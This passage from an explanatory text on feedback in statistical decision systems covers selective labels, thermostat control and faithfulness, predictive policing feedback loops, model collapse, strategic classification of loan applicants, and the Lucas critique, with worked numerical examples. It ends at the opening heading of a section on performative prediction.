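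Any single number for these cases depends on an assumption. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose treating cases that experts consistently reject as if they had turned out badly. This works if the experts are right, but it reproduces any mistake they share. Another approach uses random assignment to judges, since a defendant whom one judge would detain may be released by another. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* applied this approach to bail judges in New York City, who are assigned nearly at random, and obtained more accurate predictions than algorithms trained only on released defendants. But if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, we learn nothing about that kind by comparing judges unless we assume that a trend among the others continues. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that all methods for filling in the missing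 outcomes depend on assumptions nobody can verify.

Rambachan and colleagues instead assume only a limit on how much the unseen cases differ from the seen ones. In the example of the judge who released 600 defendants, 20 per cent of those released missed their trial. If the relatives are again not on record and we assume nothing about the 400 detained, the overall rate could be anywhere from 12 to 52 per cent. If we assume that the detained would have missed their trials at between one and three times the rate of those released, the range narrows to 20 to 36 per cent, which includes the true rate of 30 per cent.

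Some decision-makers can collect the missing outcomes. A bank could approve a random 2 per cent of the applicants it would normally reject and give each of them a weight of 50. It would know the selection probabilities because it had chosen them. However, it would lose money on some of these loans, and its estimates would be imprecise with so few cases. A court has much less freedom to release defendants at random.

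## Feedback: when a system's output returns as its input

A system has feedback when its output returns as part of its input. For example, a bank's lending rule determines which loans produce repayment data, and the bank later uses those data to revise the rule. A thermostat uses feedback to cancel disturbances, while a police force that patrols wherever it has recorded crime can amplify chance differences in its crime records. In both cases, someone who only observes the system in operation can badly misjudge the mechanisms inside it.

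### A heater that seems to have no effect

Let T be a room's temperature in degrees above or below the thermostat's setting. O is the deviation that the weather alone would cause, and H is the contribution of the heating, which is negative when the heating runs less than usual. Suppose that

T = O + H
H = −O + e

where O has a standard deviation of 10 and e, the controller's error, is independent of O and has a standard deviation of 0.5. Substituting the second equation into the first gives T = e, so the room stays close to the setting in any weather.

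Each degree of heating warms the room by one degree, but data from the room suggest otherwise. The covariance of H and T is the variance of e, which is 0.25, and the variance of H is 100.25. Therefore

correlation of H and T = 0.25 / (10.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.05
slope of T on H = 0.25 / 100.25 ≈ 0.0025

A regression of temperature on heating alone therefore gives an estimate that is a four-hundredth of the true effect, and more data would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. An owner who believed the estimate might switch the controller off to save money. H would then stay at 0, T would equal O, and the standard deviation of the room's temperature would rise from 0.5 to 10 degrees.

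Measuring the weather as well recovers the mechanism. On days with the same O, heating and temperature differ only through e, so a regression of T on both H and O gives each a coefficient of 1. This works only if the controller makes some errors, since a perfect one would make H equal to −O, and heating would not vary between days with the same O. The weather data must also be nearly complete. If a tenth of the variance of O comes from unmeasured influences, the coefficient on H falls from 1 to 0.25/10.25, or about 0.024.

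The thermostat has no outdoor sensor and reacts only to the room temperature. The equation H = −O + e describes where the loop settles. If new insulation doubled the effect of the heating, the loop would settle at H = (−O + e)/2 instead. The equation for heating therefore depends by influence on the physics of the room, although the thermostat works as before.

### Control and hidden causation

Many methods that infer causal graphs from data assume faithfulness, which means that variables are statistically independent only where the graph requires it. Under this assumption, independence is evidence that there is no causal link. Two effects could cancel exactly, but the probability of that would be zero if their strengths arose by chance.

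A controller produces this cancellation by design. The weather affects the room directly with a strength of 1 and through the heating with a strength of −1, so O and T are independent. Given enough data, a standard algorithm would find that weather and temperature are each associated with heating but not with each other. It would infer the graph O → H ← T, in which heating affects nothing.

In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a controller that senses only the variable it controls and changes its output at a rate proportional to the error. In the notation of the heating example, its rule is dH/dt = −kT. The output had a correlation of 0.002 with the controlled variable and −0.999 with the disturbance. The disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable, yet the correlation between the disturbance and that variable was 0.043, which is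 within the range expected by chance.

The near-zero correlation between H and T has a simple explanation. T is proportional to the rate at which H changes, and over any period

∫ H · (dH/dt) dt = ½ (H_end² − H_start²).

If H stays within bounds, the average product of H and its rate of change is negligible over a long recording, so the two are uncorrelated. The result holds for any value of k that keeps the loop stable, which is why Kennaway calls the violation of faithfulness robust.

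A controller that instead sets the heating in proportion to the deviation, with H = −19T, produces a perfect negative correlation between H and T. A regression of T on H then gives a slope of −1/19, as if heating cooled the room.

Experiments help, but a hidden controller can make their results misleading. If someone puts a candle next to a thermostat, the heating runs less and the rest of the room gets colder. An experimenter who did not know about the thermostat might look for a mechanism by which the furnace detects candles. To find hidden controllers, Kennaway recommends disturbing a variable in a way that ought to change it and, if it barely moves, looking for something else that changes to oppose the disturbance.

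### Cyclic causal models

Heating affects temperature and temperature affects heating, so a graph of the loop needs a cycle, which ordinary causal graphs do not allow. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) develops a theory of models with cycles. One way to get such a model is to describe how a system changes over time and keep only its equilibrium states.

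For the proportional controller, the equations are T = O + H and H = −19T. Their only solution is T = O/20 and H = −0.95 O. If we fix the heating at 5, H = 5 replaces the second equation, and the model correctly gives T = O + 5. We can also eliminate T and keep only H = −0.95 O, which treats the room as a black box between weather and heating. Bongers and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a reduced model like this still correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the remaining variables.

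An acyclic model always has exactly one solution for given noise, but a cyclic one may have none or several. Intervening on a cyclic model that has one solution can leave it with none or several. Suppose a faulty heater adds a degree for every degree the room is above its setting (H = T), and an air conditioner removes two (C = −2T). Then T = O + H + C = O + T − 2T, so T = O/2. Switching off the air conditioner leaves T = O + T, which has no solution unless O is exactly 0. The real room would keep getting warmer or colder, which a model of equilibrium states cannot describe.

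### Police patrols that follow their own records

Feedback can also run through data. Predictive policing systems use past crime records to decide where to send officers, and the crimes those officers discover become new records. The selective labels from one day's patrols therefore affect where officers go the next day. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn model to represent this loop.

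Suppose a city has one officer and two districts with the same crime rate, and an urn starts with one ball for each district. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, the urn gains another ball for that district.

After the first discovery, the urn holds two balls for one district and one for the other. After the second, the counts are 3 and 1, 2 and 2, or 1 and 3, each with a probability of one third. For example, the probability of 3 and 1 is 1/2 × 2/3. After the third, there are four possible counts, each with a probability of one quarter, and the pattern continues. In the long run, the first district's share of patrols settles at a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. So there is a 40 per cent chance that one of the two identical districts ends up with more than 80 per cent of the patrols.

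A longer history makes the outcome less random but preserves any bias the history contains. If the urn starts with 60 balls for one district and 40 for the other, the first district's long-run share has a mean of 0.6 and usually ends up within 0.1 of that. The system makes this error because it counts crimes without dividing by patrols, even though its records contain the data needed to correct it: the number of crimes discovered per patrol is the same in both districts.

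Ensign and colleagues prove that if two districts' crime rates differ even slightly, for example 10 and 11 per cent per visit, the district with more crime eventually receives all the patrols. This can take an extremely long time. If we ignore chance and start with one ball for each district, that district would have two thirds of the patrols after about 2,000 of its crimes had entered the records, but would reach 90 per cent only after 31 billion. For rates this close, early luck matters more in practice than which district eventually wins. In a simulation with data from Oakland, the rates differed more and the urn gradually discarded old records. The district with more crime approached 100 per cent of the patrols within 1,000 days, although its crime rate justified only 56.7 per cent.

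Residents' crime reports do not depend on where police patrol, so including them weakens the feedback loop. If two districts have crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the quieter one should get 48 per cent of the patrols. Under the paper's formula, it gets 38 per cent if reports carry a tenth of the weight and 46 per cent if they carry half. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

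The proposed correction discards records in proportion to patrols. If 90 per cent of patrols go to district A, the system drops 90 per cent of the crimes discovered there and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. With a crime rate of 10 per cent and 1,000 patrols, officers would discover about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, and the system would keep 9 from each. In general, if A's share of patrols is x, the chances of adding a ball are

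for A: x · λ_A · (1 − x)
for B: (1 − x) · λ_B · x

so new balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates λ_A and λ_B, whatever x is. The idea is the same as inverse probability weighting, so it cannot help with a district that gets no patrols. It also relies on officers discovering crime at its true rate. When Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to simulated patrols directed by PredPol, a commercial system, its predictions fluctuated around the right ratio instead of varying wildly between runs. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) notes that corrections of this kind are designed for systems trained on arrest data and so do not cover bias from other sources.

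### What happened in real cities

Results from field trials are less alarming, although the trials did not test the loop directly. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested crime forecasts in three police divisions in Los Angeles and two in Kent, England. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) then examined arrests from the Los Angeles trial. According to CPO Magazine's *Does Predictive Policing Really Result in Biased Arrests?*, it found no statistically significant evidence of racial bias.

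The original trials compared the software with maps made by human crime analysts. Those analysts may rely on the same skewed records, so similar arrests under both methods would not show that either is unbiased. The trials could also have been too short to detect a loop that builds up over years. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* points out that several of the 2015 authors had a financial stake in PredPol, and that a randomised evaluation of another system in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

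The urn model leaves out any effect of patrols on crime itself. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) found that algorithm-directed police presence reduced serious property crime in a large American jurisdiction. If patrols also reduce the crimes that officers would discover, the loop partly corrects itself. Suppose that patrolling a district all the time would cut its crime by a fifth, and that lighter patrols have a proportional effect. Two districts with equal crime rates would then drift towards equal patrols. With rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the quieter district would settle at 29 per cent of the patrols, still well below 48 per cent but far from zero.

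The neighbourhoods harmed vary with the city and the data. In Oakland, an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that the system concentrated police in Black neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found feedback in Baltimore too, but no bias specifically against Black neighbourhoods. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate there than the older practice of patrolling known hotspots, but it amplified bias faster in most scenarios.

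### Models trained on their own output

Text and images made by AI models end up on the web, where developers collect data to train later models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) warned that this loop would degrade the models, an effect called model collapse. Early on, a model loses information about rare cases. Later, its output looks little like the original data and is often much less varied.

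Even a perfect learner would lose rare cases. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 concerns some obscure topic, and each generation trains on 1,000 sentences sampled from the previous model. The chance that a sample contains no sentence on the topic is 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. A model that reproduces the frequencies in that sample will never write about the topic, and neither will any of its successors.

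Shumailov and colleagues also proved that if each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous generation, the variance shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this distance grows because the mean takes a small random step in every generation, not because rare cases are lost. With 100 samples per generation, the root-mean-square drift of the mean after 100 generations is one original standard deviation.

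Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned successive generations of OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, each on text generated by the one before. Later generations became worse at predicting the original text, but the decline was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data on the web do not replace old data. They studied a chain of linear regressions in which each model produces the outcomes for the next training set. If each set replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the sets accumulate, the i-th set is only 1/i of the data, so its noise adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total error is then the first model's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table shows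 the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generations | New data replace old | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The middle column shows that a larger training set is not enough by itself. The original data have to remain in it.

Small language models trained on children's stories showed the same pattern. Their error rose when new data replaced the old, and stayed level or fell when data accumulated. For a model of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and the model no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

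Whether accumulation prevents collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined, and Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in 28 papers. For Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a model avoids collapse if its error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the regression in the table collapses, because its error is 1.63 with one real set and 99 synthetic ones but would have fallen to about 0.01 with 100 real sets.

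### How much real data is enough?

New human writing also keeps appearing on the web, mixed with synthetic text that developers cannot reliably identify. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse this case for normal distributions. Every batch contains some real and some synthetic samples without labels, and the model trains on everything collected so far. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth exactly when

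Σ (real share of batch t) × (batch t's share of all data so far) = ∞.

With batches of equal size, batch t makes up about 1/t of the data, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Any fixed share of real data, even 1 per cent, is therefore enough for the estimates to converge to the true values. A share that shrinks like 1/log t is also enough, but one that shrinks like 1/√t is not. When the condition fails, the estimates settle away from the true values, but the estimated variance does not vanish as it does when new data replace the old. Starting from 100 real samples, its expected value never falls below 98 per cent of the true variance.

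But convergence can be very slow. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the mean's squared error falls at the best possible rate, and halving it takes about twice as much data. If 90 per cent is synthetic, halving it takes about 32 times as much. Turgeman and Tirer conclude that detecting synthetic data is still worthwhile.

Other recent results are less encouraging. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that a small fixed proportion is not enough. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. These results do not necessarily contradict the convergence theorem, which concerns normal distributions and infinitely many batches. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that biased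 selection of samples can also speed up collapse.

Generative models have kept improving while synthetic text spread across the web, which counts against the most dramatic predictions. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in average error as long as developers keep their real data, but they expect models to lose some rare cases. Average error is a poor way to detect this loss. If all cases start with the same error, and the error then increases tenfold on a type that makes up one in 1,000 cases, the average rises by less than 1 per cent.

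## People who change their behaviour because of a predictor

Many people try to influence the systems that judge them, unlike the residents of the two districts in the urn model of police patrols. An applicant who learns that a lender favours people who make many phone calls may start making more calls. A strategic response is a change people make to their features because of the rule that judges them. It can break the relation between features and outcomes that the rule relied on or improve the outcomes, depending on which features people change.

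### A lender raises its threshold

The standard model of this situation comes from *Strategic Classification*, a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. An institution publishes a rule, and each person with features x then chooses new features x′ to maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the value of the decision the person gets and c(x, x′) is the cost of the change. People therefore change their features if the gain exceeds the cost, and they go no further than they need to. As Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) point out in *Causal Strategic Classification*, the original model assumes that true outcomes stay the same, so every change amounts to fooling the system.

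Suppose 1,000 loan applicants start with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those who start at 60 or above would repay. Approval is worth 10 to each applicant. Raising the score by one point costs 1 and doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 60, all applicants who start at 50 or above will reach 60. (We assume that someone who starts at exactly 50, and so breaks even, also raises their score.) If the lender raises the threshold to 70, only those who start at 60 or above will reach it.

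| | Threshold 60, nobody responds | Threshold 60, everybody responds | Threshold 70, everybody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Approved applicants who default | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total spent by applicants who would default | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Total spent by applicants who would repay | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The higher threshold restores the lender's accuracy, since the lender approves the same 400 people as before anyone responded. But the applicants who started between 60 and 70, who already qualified, now spend an average of 5 to get a loan worth 10. Someone who started at 61 spends 9.

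The lender's rule also influences P(Y|X), the relation between score and repayment. Before the lender published the rule, an applicant with a score of 60 would repay. With the threshold at 60, about 100 people end up at exactly 60, and nearly all of them will default.

The lender could choose 70 only because it knew how far applicants would raise their scores. If approval were worth 15, applicants from 55 upward would reach 70, and 50 of them would default. Choosing a threshold is harder still if applicants differ in what they pay to raise their scores. Suppose that, at every score, half the applicants pay 0.50 per point and the other half pay 2. With the threshold at 70, the lender approves the first group from 50 upward and the second only from 65, so it makes 50 bad loans and rejects 25 people who would have repaid. Every threshold from 65 to 80 leads to 75 mistakes, and no other threshold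 leads to fewer. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik describe such information as muddled, because a high score can mean either that someone is a good borrower or that they can raise their score easily.

Differences in cost can also help the lender. If each point costs 0.50 for applicants who would repay and 2 for those who would default, any threshold from 65 to 80 separates the two groups perfectly. Michael Spence's 1973 model of education as a signal to employers works the same way, because education is less costly for able people.

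### Gaming and improvement

Some changes do affect the outcome. A student who studies because of an exam may learn something, and a borrower who raises their income to get a loan may find it easier to repay. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) use causal models to separate the two cases in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Gaming changes the prediction and leaves the true outcome as it was, while improvement changes the true outcome for the better. They measure the improvement that a rule f brings about as

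I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y].

The first term is the counterfactual outcome that people with these original features would have had after the change. If I(f) is positive, the rule encourages improvement on average.

Their example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and edit. The company's rule will raise applicants' skill if contributing makes people better programmers, but if skilled programmers simply tend to contribute more, the extra contributions will leave skill unchanged. Applicants may behave the same in both cases, and the company's past data may look the same too.

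One might expect that a rule rewards improvement only if it uses causal features, which bring about the outcome. Miller and colleagues show that this is wrong. Suppose practice raises skill one for one, and the company rewards only contributions, which do not affect skill. An applicant can increase practice by a and contributions by b at a cost of

½(2a² − 2ab + b²).

The middle term means that people who practise more find it easier to contribute. If each contribution is worth 1, the applicant's best choice is a = 1 and b = 2, which costs 1. Making two extra contributions without practising would cost 2. The applicant's skill therefore rises by one, even though the company never looks at practice. Without the middle term, the applicant would not practise more and would only be gaming the rule. The effect of a rule thus depends on people's costs as well as on the causal graph.

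Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules that reward improvement is as hard as discovering the causal graph. For example, suppose a program takes data and a description of how hard each variable is for people to change, and either returns a rule that rewards improvement or reports that none exists. We give it the data on contributions and skill, and specify that changing anything except contributions is too hard. A correct program would return a rule exactly when contributions cause skill. But the joint distribution alone cannot show whether they do, just as the arithmetic could not show whether altitude causes temperature. A program that always answers correctly must therefore use causal information from another source, such as experiments or assumptions.

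Institutions that skip this step can easily guess wrong. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not raise productivity, although it sounds like a good way to do so. They add that the word "gaming" often carries a moral judgement made from the viewpoint of whoever runs the system. The applicants who had to go from 61 to 70 were gaming by this definition, although they deserved their loans.

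### Two kinds of shift

A lender may care only about predicting repayment, whether or not borrowers improve. Horowitz and Rosenfeld examine how accuracy changes when people respond strategically to a predictor and the outcome depends on both a causal feature and something the lender cannot observe. A spurious feature, which correlates with the outcome but does not cause it, can still be useful in this setting because it provides evidence about the unobserved cause.

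Suppose half of all applicants have savings, which the lender cannot see, and half have taken a budgeting course. The chance of repayment is 40 per cent, plus 30 points for people with savings and 20 points for people who have taken the course. In one version, savings are equally common among people with and without the course. In another, 80 per cent of those who took the course have savings, compared with 20 per cent of the others. In the last column, nobody has taken the course, and the lender looks instead at whether applicants have a professional-looking email address, which has no effect on repayment but has the same link to savings as the course does in the second version. In each case, the lender then rewards the feature, either the course or the email address, and everybody acquires it.

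| Repayment rate | Course, unrelated to savings | Course, linked to savings | Email address, linked to savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the feature, before | 75% | 84% | 64% |
| People without the feature, before | 55% | 46% | 46% |
| Everyone, before | 65% | 65% | 55% |
| Everyone, once all have the feature | 75% | 75% | 55% |

If the course is unrelated to savings, the old prediction of 75 per cent for people who have taken it remains correct. This is a covariate shift. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that any rule the institution publishes leads to a covariate shift if the rule uses only causal features and these are independent of the unobserved causes.

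Adopting the email address changes P(Y|X) as well as P(X). People who adopt it repay at the same rate as before, so the repayment rate among people with the address becomes an average over old and new holders. Similarly, in the loan example, the people with a score of 60 were a mixture of everyone who had started between 50 and 60.

The middle column shows why independence matters. The course raises repayment from 65 to 75 per cent, but the lender expected 84 per cent. Part of the old difference in repayment came from savings, which people do not acquire by taking a course. Using a causal feature is therefore not enough to keep P(Y|X) stable.

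Horowitz and Rosenfeld also built a learning method that anticipates both the changed features and the changed outcomes. On card fraud data, it reached 86.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.4 per cent for a method that anticipated only the changed features and 66.7 per cent for one that anticipated neither. More outcomes improved under the method that anticipated both, but people's average welfare, meaning the value of the decisions minus the cost of the changes, was −0.48, compared with 0.25 under the method that anticipated neither. The features came from real data, but Horowitz and Rosenfeld simulated the responses and the resulting outcomes.

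### When a causal rule makes no errors

In the loan example, a threshold of 70 was right only for people willing to spend exactly 10. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* whether a rule can remain accurate however much people are willing to spend. Their causal graph is

X_c → Y ← U → X_s.

X_c stands for the causal features, such as income, and X_s for the spurious ones, such as education in the loan example. U is an unobserved common cause of the outcome and the spurious features, such as social background. Each person has a budget δ, the value of a positive decision, and makes the change that secures a positive decision using the least of that budget.

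Góis and colleagues first suppose that X_c and U together fully determine the outcome. A value of X_c is ambiguous if the outcome there still depends on U. The main assumption is that this ambiguity is bounded, meaning that from any ambiguous point, a change of at most some fixed size in the causal features leads to a point where the outcome is good for every value of U. They also assume that the outcome depends on a continuous score, and that raising a causal feature never helps under one value of U and hurts under another.

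Under these assumptions, they prove that whenever everyone's budget exceeds a finite minimum, the same rule, based only on causal features, makes no errors after people respond.

Their worked example has one causal feature, X_c, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a hidden variable, U, that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome is good if X_c + 0.5U is at least 0. Values of X_c that are at least −0.5 but below 0 are ambiguous, because the outcome is then good only if U = 1. The rule approves everyone whose X_c is at least 0.

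| Budget | Who moves up to 0 | Share approved | Share misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | From −0.2 | 60% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | From −0.5 | 75% | 0% |
| 0.8 | From −0.8 | 90% | 0% |

The rule is stricter than it needs to be for people with U = 1, so it wrongly rejects some of them if nobody responds. Once budgets are large enough for everyone in the ambiguous range to move, they all leave it, and everyone who arrives at 0 has a good outcome. Larger budgets do no harm because people can only get approved by changing something that affects the outcome. If the rule also used the spurious feature, some people would use their budget to change that feature instead and remain bad risks.

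Góis and colleagues found that the best linear rule in this example uses the spurious feature when the budget is below 1/3. At 1/3, the best rule changes abruptly to the purely causal one. Between 1/3 and 1/2, the causal rule still makes errors, but no other linear rule makes fewer.

People with U = 1 in the ambiguous range would have had good outcomes anyway, so their effort is wasted. Whether the population as a whole gains depends on how much a wrong approval harms the person who gets it, for example a borrower who later loses a home. With a budget of 0.5, people gain 0.31 each on average under the causal rule. The rule that would be most accurate if nobody responded gives them 0.38, but it wrongly approves 16 per cent of them. The causal rule is better for people on average if the later harm from a wrong approval is more than about 0.43, which is less than the 0.5 an approval is worth.

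### When the outcome remains uncertain

The result of no errors depends on causal features being able to settle the outcome. If U always matters, or if chance plays a part, Góis and colleagues instead split the expected logarithmic loss of a rule trained on data from before people responded:

loss = incomplete-information error + transfer error + entropy.

The entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew U. The incomplete-information error is the loss that the best possible rule of the same type would still have on the new data because U is not observed. The transfer error is the additional loss from learning on the old data.

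A rule that uses only causal features has no transfer error, because the relation between X_c and Y stays the same. This requires U to be independent of X_c, as it is in the paper's graph, so the budgeting course linked to savings would not qualify. The rule's incomplete-information error cannot exceed the entropy of U, which is 0.69 nats if U has two equally likely values. A rule that also uses spurious features uses more information, but its transfer error has no upper limit.

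To see how the transfer error can grow, suppose a bank approves only people whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 99 per cent. Applicants change their spurious features until the model predicts exactly 99 per cent, but in fact 70 per cent of them repay. The average loss among these people is

−0.7 ln 0.99 − 0.3 ln 0.01 = 1.39.

A correct prediction of 70 per cent would have had a loss of 0.61, so the transfer error is 0.78. The transfer error would be 0.15 if the bank required 90 per cent and 2.15 if the bank required 99.99 per cent.

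The better choice of features therefore depends on what people find easy to change. In the simulations, the rule that used all features did much worse than the causal rule when spurious features were much easier to change than causal ones. It did slightly better when causal features were much easier to change, because people left the spurious features mostly alone and those features still provided evidence about U.

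All of these experiments are synthetic. One set used incomes and ages from a real credit data set, but Góis and colleagues had to generate the hidden variable, the outcomes and the responses themselves, because no real data set records what each person's outcome would have been after a change. The experiments confirm that the mathematics works as described, but they do not show whether real borrowers respond this way or whether a bank could identify the causal features.

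### Phone users in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment with real people. Lenders in Kenya use data on how people use their phones to decide who gets a small loan. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded the phone use of 1,557 people recruited in Nairobi and paid them according to what it recorded.

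In some weeks, participants had no incentive to change their behaviour. In others, the app paid them a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent, which showed how easily they could change it. An extra US cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while an extra cent for each person called during working hours led them to call only about 0.5 more people.

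In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about 10 dollars) to anyone it classified as, for example, a high earner. There were two classification rules, one produced by a standard method and the other by a method that anticipates manipulation. Some participants saw the formula and could test different behaviours on a calculator, while others knew only which characteristic the app was predicting.

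The standard method chooses weights β to fit the behaviour x that people show without incentives. The robust method assumes that people will shift their behaviour to x + C⁻¹β, where C contains the estimated costs of changing each behaviour, and chooses the weights that fit best after the shift. The standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent. The estimated cost of changing this behaviour is 0.035, so a typical person should send about 11 fewer texts (0.395/0.035). The robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents per text, for a predicted drop of about 3, although it also deducted 0.121 cents for texts in the evening. The two rules gave similar weight to outgoing calls, which are about 17 times as costly to change.

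The table shows the typical size of the prediction errors (root-mean-square) in dollars. The pooled figures combine income, intelligence and overall phone activity.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, formula hidden | 3.24 | 3.23 |
| Income, formula shown | 3.87 | 3.66 |
| All three traits, formula hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| All three traits, formula shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Showing the formula raised the standard rule's pooled error by 23 per cent. When the formulas were shown, the robust rule's error was 13 per cent lower than the standard rule's, and only 8 per cent higher than the standard rule's error with its formula hidden.

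These gains are less certain than the evidence that people respond to simple payments. The income comparison among participants who were shown the formula uses only 91 person-weeks of data under the standard rule and 74 under the robust one. The standard formula rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. Participants who saw it made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts than in weeks without incentives, but both estimates were too noisy to rule out no change. Phone use also predicted income very poorly to begin with, explaining about 2 per cent of its variation. The experiment is therefore better evidence about manipulation than about whether phone data can identify high earners.

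Few institutions can run an experiment like this before they publish a rule. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a later version of the study, tests a cheaper approach, which is to ask people hypothetical questions about how they would respond. The cost of changing the number of texts sent, as estimated from the answers, was more than a hundred times too high. Even so, the paper's model predicts that an income rule based on these answers would have an error of 3.64 dollars when people are shown the formula, compared with 3.88 for the standard rule and 3.59 for a rule based on the experiment.

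### The Lucas critique

Economists know this problem from a 1976 paper in which Robert Lucas argued that relations estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the behaviour that produced the old data.

Inflation and unemployment are the usual example. Suppose that, in per cent,

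unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

While people expect inflation of 2 per cent, unemployment follows the line 6 − 0.5 × inflation. A government that relies on this line might raise inflation to 6 per cent to bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. This works only until people expect 6 per cent inflation, when the line becomes 8 − 0.5 × inflation and unemployment returns to 5 per cent.

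The government is in the same position as the lender whose applicants move to 60. Each has estimated a relation that its own rule influences, and the relation stops holding once it is used. Decades earlier, Haavelmo and Frisch described such relations as not autonomous.

Lucas concluded that economists should model how people make decisions and use that model to predict how they will behave under a new policy. Similarly, Björkegren and colleagues estimate the cost of changing each behaviour, and they describe their work as a machine learning interpretation of Lucas. The approach works only if these costs stay the same. People may find easier ways to change a behaviour once doing so earns them money, so Björkegren and colleagues held focus groups to find such tricks and explained them to participants in advance.

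### Do people know the rule?

All of these models assume that people know the rule and can act on it. Often people don't know it, and the Kenyan experiment offers some support for this objection. Participants who saw no formula made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the income rule rewarded, although these changes too could have been due to chance. The two income rules did equally well among these participants.

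A robust rule can even do harm if few people respond. If nobody in the loan example changes their score, a threshold of 70 rejects 100 applicants who would have repaid. If 30 per cent respond, a threshold of 60 leads to 30 bad loans, while a threshold of 70 rejects 70 good applicants. If both mistakes count equally, the higher threshold is better only when more than half of the applicants respond. If a bad loan costs the lender four times as much as a lost customer, the higher threshold is better when more than a fifth respond.

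But the share who respond can grow. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for larger loans was among the five most common reasons for saving money in digital accounts. They also cite a Colombian welfare programme in which local officials learned the eligibility rule. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. Some laws, such as the European Union's data protection regulation, also require institutions to explain automated decisions.

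People also differ in how well they can respond. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that in Kenya, someone at the 90th percentile of ability finds it 2.5 times as easy to change their phone use as someone at the 10th. A standard rule is still not safe, because unequal responses distort how people rank. If everyone could shift their behaviour equally, their ranking would stay the same and the institution could simply adjust its threshold.

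Whether to anticipate manipulation therefore depends on how likely the rule is to become known and on how much accuracy the precaution sacrifices. In Kenya the loss was small. In weeks without incentives, the robust rule's error was the same as the standard rule's for income, at 3.55 dollars, and was 5 cents higher for the three traits together.

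## Predictions that change what they predict

Applicants who raise their scores are trying to influence a predictor, but a prediction can also change its own outcome when nobody is trying to influence anything. If a bank charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a probable default, the higher payments make a default more likely. If a navigation app reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it. Researchers call such predictions performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" carries out an act instead of describing one.

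### The distribution map

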